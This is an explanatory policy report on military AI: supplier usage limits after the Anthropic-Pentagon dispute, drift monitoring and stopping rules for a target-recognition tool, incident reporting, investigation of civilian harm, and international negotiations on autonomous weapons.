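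Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a memo to staff, Amodei, who runs a rival company, dismissed OpenAI's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". On May 1 the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. These suppliers presumably accepted "any lawful use", since the January strategy requires it, but few details of their contracts are public.

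### The supplier, the military or the legislature

The law sets no maximum error rate, so a contract that allows any lawful use can allow a model to do work it does badly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that it is still unsettled who has the authority to set limits on use.

One argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know best how their models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A supplier can also refuse before anyone gets hurt, which matters when the government has so few testers. Kane and Chaudhry dislike leaving such decisions to companies, but they think the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim that it alone should make them.

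However, Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its limits. When one company refuses, the military can also buy from another whose model may be worse at the task.

The military can see classified test results and knows whether a weapon will search an empty sea or a busy town. A supplier's blanket ban would apply equally to both, and might remain in force even after tests had shown that the model made fewer mistakes than people. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical tool is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. This is a good argument against needing a company's permission in the middle of a battle, but a weaker one for letting the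 Pentagon set all the limits itself, because the department that judges whether a model is good enough has also set itself a 30-day deadline for using it.

Congress can bind both the Pentagon and every supplier, so a company that respected a limit wouldn't lose business to a less careful rival. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive a statute, and a new defence secretary can't withdraw one. Legislators also have the best claim to decide how far the military may watch US citizens, which is only partly a question of accuracy. But Congress is slow to pass and update laws.

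Congress is therefore best placed to set limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, preferably by requiring measured error rates rather than naming technologies. The military can set narrower limits for each mission. Suppliers should have to state in the contract what they have tested and where they expect their model to fail, and they should not risk losing the contract for doing so. If the image tool's supplier wrote that it had never tested the tool at night, the army could still use it then, but a named officer would have to accept the risk.

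## Monitoring systems in use, stopping them and learning from errors

An officer who accepts an untested risk needs to find out quickly if it turns out badly. Even a fully tested system needs monitoring, because its error rate can change after fielding, which is called *drift*. If crops turn brown, the enemy buys better camouflage netting or the supplier retrains the model, a tool that wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary vehicles in spring may flag 4% in August. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system for drift.

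### The procedure after fielding

For the image-recognition tool, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Record the pictures the tool received, what it flagged and what people then decided. The log has to include unflagged vehicles, or nobody can look for misses later.
2. Each week, draw a random sample from the log and find out what those vehicles really were.
3. Compare the result with the error rate from testing, separately for each terrain if the sample is big enough.
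4. If the rate passes a limit that the ministry set in advance, restrict the tool or stop it.
5. Investigate the cause.
6. Tell the supplier and every other unit that uses the tool.
7. Return it to full use once the repaired version has passed its tests.

Congress has considered requiring parts of this. Senator Gillibrand's bill would require logging and continuous monitoring before the Pentagon approved any AI that supports lethal targeting, including software that only recommends targets. It also comes closest to requiring a stopping rule, because operators would need clear procedures for overriding the system or switching it off, and a statement of "the circumstances requiring such actions".

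Coons and Reed's bill, also before the U.S. Senate, would require monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and the way people use a system. But each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". A tool updated monthly could go through 36 versions in that time, each much like the one before. The bill would require the service that owns a system to notice when changes call for new tests, so much would depend on how carefully the service checked for those changes.

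The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to keep benchmarking models after deployment to catch drift, but notes that experts haven't agreed how often to do this and asks the department to study the question. The interval should depend on how quickly a fault does harm. At 4%, the tool raises 198 extra false alarms a day, or nearly 1,400 a week, so a yearly check would be almost useless.

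### A stopping rule for the image tool

Suppose analysts confirm each week that 500 vehicles from the sample were not launchers. At the 2% rate found in testing, the tool would have wrongly flagged about 10 of them. The number varies by chance, so an alarm set at 11 would sound about two weeks in five even if the tool's error rate had not changed. An alarm set at 20 would sound by chance about once in six years.

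But this alarm is also slow to catch a real fault. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the expected number of false flags is exactly 20, so the alarm sounds only about every other week. If the rate rises only to 3%, the alarm sounds about one week in eight.

A larger sample helps because chance matters less. If analysts check *n* ordinary vehicles and the tool wrongly flags a share *p*, then

$$\text{expected false flags} = np \qquad \text{typical variation} = \sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

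With four times as many vehicles, the gap between the counts expected at a 2% rate and a 4% rate quadruples, while the typical variation in those counts only doubles.

| Ordinary vehicles checked each week | Alarm set at | Chance it sounds at 2% | Chance it sounds at 4% | Work at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 | 8% | 90% | 83 hours |
| 500 | 20 | 0.3% | 53% | 83 hours |
| 2,000 | 60 | 0.2% | 99% | 333 hours |

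The larger sample takes 250 more hours of work every week. If the tool only directs analysts' attention, the extra work isn't worthwhile, because a doubled error rate wastes about 115 hours a week at five minutes per false alarm, and only in the weeks when the rate has doubled. An army using the tool this way could keep the small weekly sample and also combine the results every four weeks, which gives a sample of 2,000 vehicles without extra checking. If the flags feed a target list, the larger sample is easier to justify.

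Neither sample is much use for measuring misses. A random sample of 500 vehicles includes about five launchers, and the tool is expected to miss only about one sampled launcher every two weeks, which is too few to show a trend.

### Why the truth is hard to establish in war

The stopping rule depends on someone being able to find out what each vehicle was. A factory inspector can pick up a part and measure it, but these vehicles are on roads the enemy controls, and a burnt wreck may not show what kind of vehicle it was.

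The vehicles that analysts can identify are also likely to be easier for the tool to classify. In a hypothetical sample of 550 vehicles, analysts confirm 500 as ordinary and can't settle the other 50. The tool flagged 10 of the first group and 15 of the second. The error rate is 2% if the unsettled cases are left out, but 4.5% if all 50 were ordinary vehicles. The army should report both figures and treat a growing number of unsettled cases as a warning in itself.

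Checking for misses after launches can make a tool's miss rate look too high. When a launcher fires, radar can trace the missile back to its starting point, and analysts can then see whether the tool flagged the vehicle. But launchers that the tool found are more likely to be destroyed before they fire. If the tool finds 90 of 100 launchers and the army destroys half of those 90, 55 are left, including the 10 it missed. The apparent miss rate is then 18%, although the real one is 10%.

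Strikes are also hard to check from the air. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported on their visits to nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq. They found that about one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate that the American-led coalition acknowledged. The gap may differ in other wars, but a military that relies on its own video to count its mistakes may greatly undercount them.

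### Restricting a tool or switching it off

When the alarm sounds, the army should at once stop passing the tool's flags to the target list. At a 4% error rate, reviewers who catch 99% of the tool's false alarms would let about four wrong vehicles through each day, twice the ministry's limit. But it may be better to leave the tool on, because it still finds far more launchers than analysts do without it, and 19% of its flags are right even at that error rate.

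Other restrictions may be enough. The army could use the stricter setting, return to an earlier version, or stop using the tool over farmland if the errors occur there. The duty officer should be able to impose any of these restrictions without asking permission, but only someone more senior should be able to lift them. An unnecessary restriction can be lifted within a few hours if the senior officer is available, while failing to impose a necessary one can lead to a strike on a bus.

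Weapons are harder to stop because the order has to reach them. If a drone loses its link, it can carry on, circle until the link returns, fly home, land or destroy itself. Each option has risks. A drone that carries on can't be called off, one that flies home may lead the enemy to the launch site, and one that destroys itself drops burning wreckage on whatever is underneath. A drone that lands may be captured. In December 2011 Iran recovered an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone, largely intact, after its operators lost control of it.

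If losing the link always ends an attack, an enemy who knows this can stop attacks with a good jammer. Suppose jamming breaks the link on 40 flights out of 100, and on 30 of those the operator had confirmed the target within the last minute. Always aborting would lose all 40 attacks, while letting the 30 continue would lose only 10 but accept the risk that something changes in the minute or so after confirmation. The stop command also needs strong authentication, because an enemy who forged it could switch off every drone in the air.

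Switching off a defence under attack can kill more people than the fault would. The restrictions on Patriot in 2003 did no damage only because Iraq had stopped firing ballistic missiles. An earlier Patriot failure, which involved no AI, shows how hard the choice can be. In the 1991 Gulf War, a small timing error in the system grew with every hour that a battery ran. Restarting the computer cleared the error but interrupted the defence for a minute or more. On February 25, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours when it searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud and did not fire. The missile killed 28 American soldiers, a day before the corrected software arrived. According to a GAO investigation in 1992, the Army had learned of the problem from Israeli data two weeks before the attack and had warned its units about "very long run times" without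 telling them how long was too long.

Crews could have managed that fault if they had been told to restart their batteries every few hours, one at a time, so that a neighbouring battery could keep watch.

Most plans for a failed system rely on people taking over, but often there aren't enough of them. If the army has moved half its analysts to other jobs since it got the tool, the rest can examine 500 vehicles a day and will find about five launchers. Gillibrand's bill would require fallback procedures before approval, but these won't work without enough analysts to carry them out. The ministry should count the available analysts every year and hold occasional unannounced drills in which they work without seeing the tool's output. The tool should keep running during drills so that the army doesn't lose the day's sightings. An older, simpler model may be a better fallback than people alone,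 if it doesn't have the same fault.

### Reporting errors and near misses

Both chambers' armed services committees included an incident-reporting scheme in their drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The more detailed one comes from the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, and MeriTalk lists it in the bill that the committee approved in June. The Pentagon would have to require prompt reports, to one official chosen by the defence secretary, whenever an AI system:

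- causes unintended harm to operations, safety or security;
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- becomes materially worse at its job, in real use or a realistic trial;
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The scheme covers near misses and weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Troops, civilian staff and contractors could report them through a protected channel, and the department couldn't punish them "on the basis of that report alone". The word "alone" weakens this protection, because a commander who resents a report can usually find another reason to punish the person who made it.

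The official would classify each case as local, programme-level or department-wide. Only department-wide cases would need a written plan and confirmation that the fixes were in place before the system could stay in use. The second condition is weak because a supplier could meet it by retraining the image tool and installing the new version, even if the error rate were still 4%. Congress would receive yearly reports from 2027 to 2031 with the number of cases and the main trends. The bill doesn't require the reports to include how many times each system was used, so Congress couldn't tell from them whether 30 incidents was a high or low rate.

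The Senate committee's draft would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, as Liang reports. Breaking Defense (2026) describes it as centralised. The committee added the repository to the language it took from Coons and Reed, whose bill has none. Gillibrand's bill has a separate list of incidents, most of which concern the security of suppliers' models, such as stolen model weights and poisoned training data. Neither scheme is law yet.

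Someone will also have to decide what to report. The image tool raises about 72,000 false alarms a year when it is working as expected, and an official would learn nothing from a report on each. A workable rule might require a report for any wrong vehicle that reaches the target list, about two a day, and for any week in which the alarm sounds.

Near misses are valuable mainly because they are much more common than wrong strikes. Suppose a system wrongly lists two vehicles a day as targets, or 60 a month, and later checks stop all but one of them before a strike. If the fault doubles, the army sees two wrong strikes in a month, but at least two would happen by chance about a quarter of the time even if the fault had not worsened. Wrong entries on the list rise from 60 to roughly 120, which would almost never happen by chance.

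### What aviation does differently

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The US aviation regulator pays for it, but NASA runs it and removes names before anyone else sees a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoids a fine or suspension, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports. Flying has become far safer since then, but better aircraft, radar and training also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from reporting. Voluntary reports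 also can't be used to measure an error rate, because people choose what to send in.

Armed forces have a harder time sharing lessons than airlines do. An airline loses nothing by publishing that a chart is confusing, but if an army tells 20 units that wet netting hides launchers, the enemy may find out. The army could send every unit the condition and the remedy, such as "don't rely on the tool after rain", and restrict the technical explanation to the engineers. The warning still has to be specific enough to use, unlike the Patriot message of 1991.

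Fear of blame is at least as big an obstacle to reporting errors. An analyst who approved the identification of a bus as a launcher may be reprimanded or prosecuted, and the analyst's superior may have promised that the tool worked. Under the House scheme, the Pentagon would have to emphasise non-punitive reporting, but reports would still go to an official inside the department, which is in a hurry to adopt AI. Aviation addressed this problem by sending reports to an agency that can't punish anyone.

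The American armed forces already separate safety investigations from legal ones after aircraft crashes. Safety investigators can promise witnesses that their statements won't be used to discipline them, while the legal investigation decides who was responsible. The same arrangement would suit AI errors. Both teams could use the system's logs, but only the safety team would hear the confidential statements. Relatives of the dead may reasonably object to any secrecy, so the legal investigation has to make a serious effort to establish responsibility.

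### Investigating civilian harm

In August 2022, a year after the mistaken strike in Afghanistan that killed 10 civilians, the Pentagon adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It called for placing specialists in the commands that plan strikes, recording and assessing reports of harm in a common way, and creating a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons. A department-wide instruction followed in December 2023. The centre was potentially the most useful part for AI errors, because it could compare cases from different commands. If three commands each investigated a strike on a misidentified truck, each might put it down to bad luck, but someone who read all three files could notice that the same software had labelled every truck.

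In 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the policy office and the centre, and the programme lost much of its staff. Congress had written the centre into law, so abolishing it is harder than cutting its staff. The instruction still exists, and the committee's draft in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) contains a section on a progress report on its implementation. No public figure shows how many mistakes the programme prevented, and it had run for less than three years when the cuts began. But the cuts removed people whose job was to find errors, so a fall in the number of confirmed cases would now be poor evidence that strikes had become more accurate. The Minab school strike came after most of the cuts, although nobody has shown that they caused it.

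Other militaries don't offer an obvious model. Britain has acknowledged one civilian death from its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, in which its aircraft released thousands of weapons. Critics attribute the low count to the amount of proof the Ministry of Defence demands. In 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government didn't publicly confirm its role until 2019, after journalists had reported it, and an independent commission finished its report only in January 2025. The commission criticised the Dutch forces' dependence on their allies' intelligence. An army that borrows an ally's target-recognition software could easily become dependent in the same way.

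Israel's General Staff has a standing fact-finding body that passes its findings to the military's chief lawyer. Four days after Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024, the military published its finding that the operators had misidentified the convoy, and it dismissed two officers. Human rights groups complain that most cases involving Palestinians take far longer and rarely lead to charges. Still, the convoy case shows that an army can reconstruct a mistaken strike within days when it chooses to.

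Investigators of any strike that involved software should get the logs at once, before routine deletion or an update makes the original output impossible to reproduce. They should also send their findings to the people who run the weekly check, because a vehicle that an investigation has identified on the ground, such as a bus, is one of the few whose true identity the army knows for certain.

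## Agreeing limits with allies and rivals

An army can investigate its own mistakes whatever other countries do, but some precautions, such as long tests, look riskier when a rival skips them. At a summit on military AI in February 2026, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but didn't want to handicap themselves against their adversaries.

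### When mutual care is stable

Suppose two rival armies each choose between careful fielding, with proper testing first, and fast fielding. If only one goes fast, it gains an advantage *g* and the other loses *l*. Going fast also costs an army *s* in failures of its own, such as friendly fire. Each army that goes fast adds a risk *r*, for both of them, that a malfunction starts a crisis. If both go fast, their advantages cancel out. Counting mutual care as zero, an army's results are:

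- fast against a careful rival: $g - s - r$
- careful against a fast rival: $-l - r$
- fast against a fast rival: $-s - 2r$

Mutual care is stable when $g < s + r$, because neither army would then gain by switching to going fast. Against a fast rival, an army does better by going fast too if $l > s + r$. The table uses invented values of 4 for *g*, 6 for *l* and 1 for *r*.

| Cost of own failures (*s*) | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Both fast | Result |
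|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −7 | −4 | Both go fast |
| 4 | −1 | −7 | −6 | Each does best by matching the other |
| 6 | −3 | −7 | −8 | Both are careful |

When the harm from failures is set at 2, the armies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each goes fast whatever the other does, and both end up with −4 when they could have had zero by taking care. When the harm is set at 4, mutual care is stable, but only if each army trusts the other. An army that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to go fast does better by going fast too. Reassurance can therefore change what an army does in this second case, but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

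If a failure lowers a side's payoff by 6, that side does better by taking care even when the other does not. People who object that unreliable systems give no advantage are in effect claiming that *s* is high or *g* is low. The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 support them, because the restrictions that followed took the batteries out of the war. The objection is less convincing for an image-recognition tool that only directs analysts' attention, which can raise many false alarms and still be useful.

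The need for a rival's promise depends on the safeguard. An army can check that its abort function works without one, since the check takes days and may save its own soldiers. Promises matter more for tests that take months. A defence ministry that doesn't measure its errors can't know how much harm its failures do, so it may join a race with rivals that it would be better off avoiding.

### What states have promised

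The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree that they should test military AI rigorously, within well-defined uses and throughout its life. The declaration also says that senior officials should oversee the uses with the gravest consequences, and that forces should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a passage the United States dropped before other states joined. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China, Russia and India had not.

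NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use contain very similar commitments on testing and deactivation, and they apply to all 32 members. Allies have a practical reason to care about each other's tests because they share target data. An army whose own tool wrongly flags only 2% of ordinary vehicles gains little from that low rate if it copies targets from an ally whose tool wrongly flags 10%. NATO's principles set no common error rate, so the army would have to ask the ally for its rate.

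The summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, have lost support from the biggest military powers. About 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a call to action at The Hague in 2023. A similar number backed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed a list of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China did. The signatories, which include Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. More specific texts may be harder to sign, and the change of government in Washington probably also reduced support.

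UN General Assembly resolutions have far more support but are less demanding. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 159 to two, with Russia and North Korea against, to affirm that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The resolution contains no standard for testing or shutdown.

None of these texts is legally binding. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same image-recognition model to a police force and an army may have to follow the Act only for the police version.

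### The November 2026 conference

The states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what should follow their expert group's work on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). A Peruvian diplomat who chaired the relevant committee proposed finishing by 2028. The United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026).

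The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut during the final night. Around 2 a.m., the draft said states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30. Løvold supports a treaty, but Jurist confirms the result. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide whether it will be binding only after drafting it.

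Binding rules under the convention are therefore at least two years away, and the same states can block them again at the end. The talks could still help reduce error, for example by producing an agreed description of good testing, because a non-binding text can contain technical detail that governments wouldn't accept as law.

Counts of how many states want a treaty vary because they measure different things. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Its wider count is 130 countries in favour, according to Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted in a UN committee in October for negotiations on "an instrument", but that wording does not specify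 whether the instrument would be binding.

### Where the main states stand

*The United States* holds that existing law already requires human judgment and that no single standard suits every weapon. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). It also argues that fixed standards would put it at a disadvantage against adversaries who have none. The Biden administration also opposed starting treaty talks, and its State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument". The US position hardened during 2026, according to a senior diplomat cited in Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). The United States voted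 for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, but in October 2026 it was one of five countries to vote against one, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

Russia also considers existing law sufficient. In a 2024 working paper, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Its delegates reportedly said in November that they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

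China has supported a ban in principle, but on very few weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it called an autonomous weapon unacceptable if it is lethal, works without any human control, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. A weapon apparently needs all five features to be banned. Harpy wouldn't be, because it attacks only radars. China would give up almost nothing under such a ban, because an army has little reason to build a weapon that it can't stop and that kills indiscriminately.

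*India* voted against the 2023 UN resolution. It has called a treaty premature and wants to keep the subject within the CCW, where it has a veto. Le Poidevin lists India and Turkey among the countries that support the American preference for guidelines.

The states that want a treaty include some with dangerous neighbours. Pakistan, India's main rival, told the November conference that it faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Norway, which borders Russia, had asked in October for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions. In March, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, by the Lieber Institute's count. Britain, France and Germany instead proposed negotiations that left open whether the result would be binding.

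The American argument that limits would give adversaries an advantage is weaker against a treaty than against a promise the United States makes alone, because a treaty would restrict adversaries too. It is still a good argument if adversaries would refuse to join or could cheat undetected.

### A treaty without the main military powers

Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, where no single state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued before the conference that willing states should do this if others refused, and Løvold now thinks they will have to. Other states did the same with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

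More than 160 states joined the mine treaty and members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. After Russia used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left the treaty. These countries had kept to the limit for years even though Russia had not joined, then dropped it once they thought a war with Russia was more likely, which in the model means their estimate of *l* had risen. Members bordering Russia would probably face the same pressure to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons that did not include Russia, though the treaty could still restrict arms sales and give other members a common standard.

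### Why software is hard to inspect

A careful state needs to know quickly if its rival cheats. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the rival gains 1 and the careful state loses 7 in each period until the careful state notices and responds.

Inspectors can count missiles or measure a gun, but two drones can look identical even if one needs an operator's approval to attack and the other doesn't. Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and secretly runs forbidden software on 50 of them. Inspectors who examined 20 drones at random would have nearly a two-in-three chance of picking at least one that runs it. But if the state had an hour's warning, it could load the permitted software onto all 50 and restore the forbidden version after the inspectors left.

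Few armies would agree to let inspectors read their software, because a rival who could study the recognition model might learn which netting hides a launcher from it.

Inspectors could instead check a program's digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the program and almost certainly changes if anyone alters the program. They could confirm that 20 drones run a registered version without reading the software itself. They still wouldn't know what that version does, or what the drones will run next week. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that states keep sealed records of each attack, including evidence that a person ordered it, and protect them with such fingerprints. If another country accused a state of an unlawful autonomous attack, the state could open the relevant record. This would help an honest state clear itself, but it depends on somebody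 noticing the attack. A record that an operator pressed "approve" also doesn't show whether the operator looked at the target.

Physical limits are easier to check than limits on software. If a loitering weapon's battery lasts 15 minutes, no software update will let it search for two hours. An inspector can measure the battery, though a crew could fit a larger one. States could also agree to keep such weapons out of a border zone, where satellites and patrols might spot the launchers. These limits reduce opportunities for error, but inspectors can't use them to check whether a person makes the decision to attack.

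### Smaller steps

States can take some useful steps even if they cannot inspect each other's software. In 2021, the analyst Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who later joined the Pentagon, proposed several, including cooperation on testing and an agreement on how autonomous vehicles should behave near foreign forces. They modeled the agreement on a 1972 accord in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for their warships' encounters at sea.

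*Sharing test methods.* The UN expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) encourages states to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily, and states could do the same with test methods. An army could explain how it checks that a drone turns back at a boundary without revealing how well the drone recognises tanks. It would want its rival's boundary checks to work, because a stray drone could start a crisis, but it has no such reason to improve the rival's aim. There is a precedent from 1962, when an American official publicly described the coded locks on US nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

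*Notice of exercises.* Under the Vienna Document, a set of European military transparency rules, states announce exercises at least 42 days ahead if they involve 9,000 or more troops. Notice makes a neighbour, or its warning software, less likely to mistake an exercise for an attack. But a few dozen people could launch a thousand drones, so a rule for autonomous weapons should count weapons as well as troops. Russia has largely stopped cooperating with the Vienna Document. Notice also gives rivals time to prepare to watch the exercise.

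*Hotlines for AI incidents.* When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Belarus warned the Polish military that stray drones were coming. Poland's top general said the warning had helped. The drones weren't known to use AI, but a similar warning could help after a software failure. A hotline works only if the other side answers, and in 2023 China declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

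The person who answers also has to believe the message. Belarus blamed jamming, but Poland's government concluded that Russia had sent the drones deliberately. An attacker would also claim that its drones had malfunctioned, so the claim alone is weak evidence. A state could make the claim more convincing by ordering the drones to land or telling the other side where they are so that it can shoot them down, since an attacker wouldn't do either. Both steps require the state to still have a working link to the drones.

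*Human control of nuclear weapons.* In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't binding and provides no way to verify compliance. It may hold anyway, because neither government gains much by letting software start a nuclear war, whatever the other does. Like the proposed American launch ban, it doesn't cover software that informs the decision, and a government might well hope to gain time by relying on AI for that.
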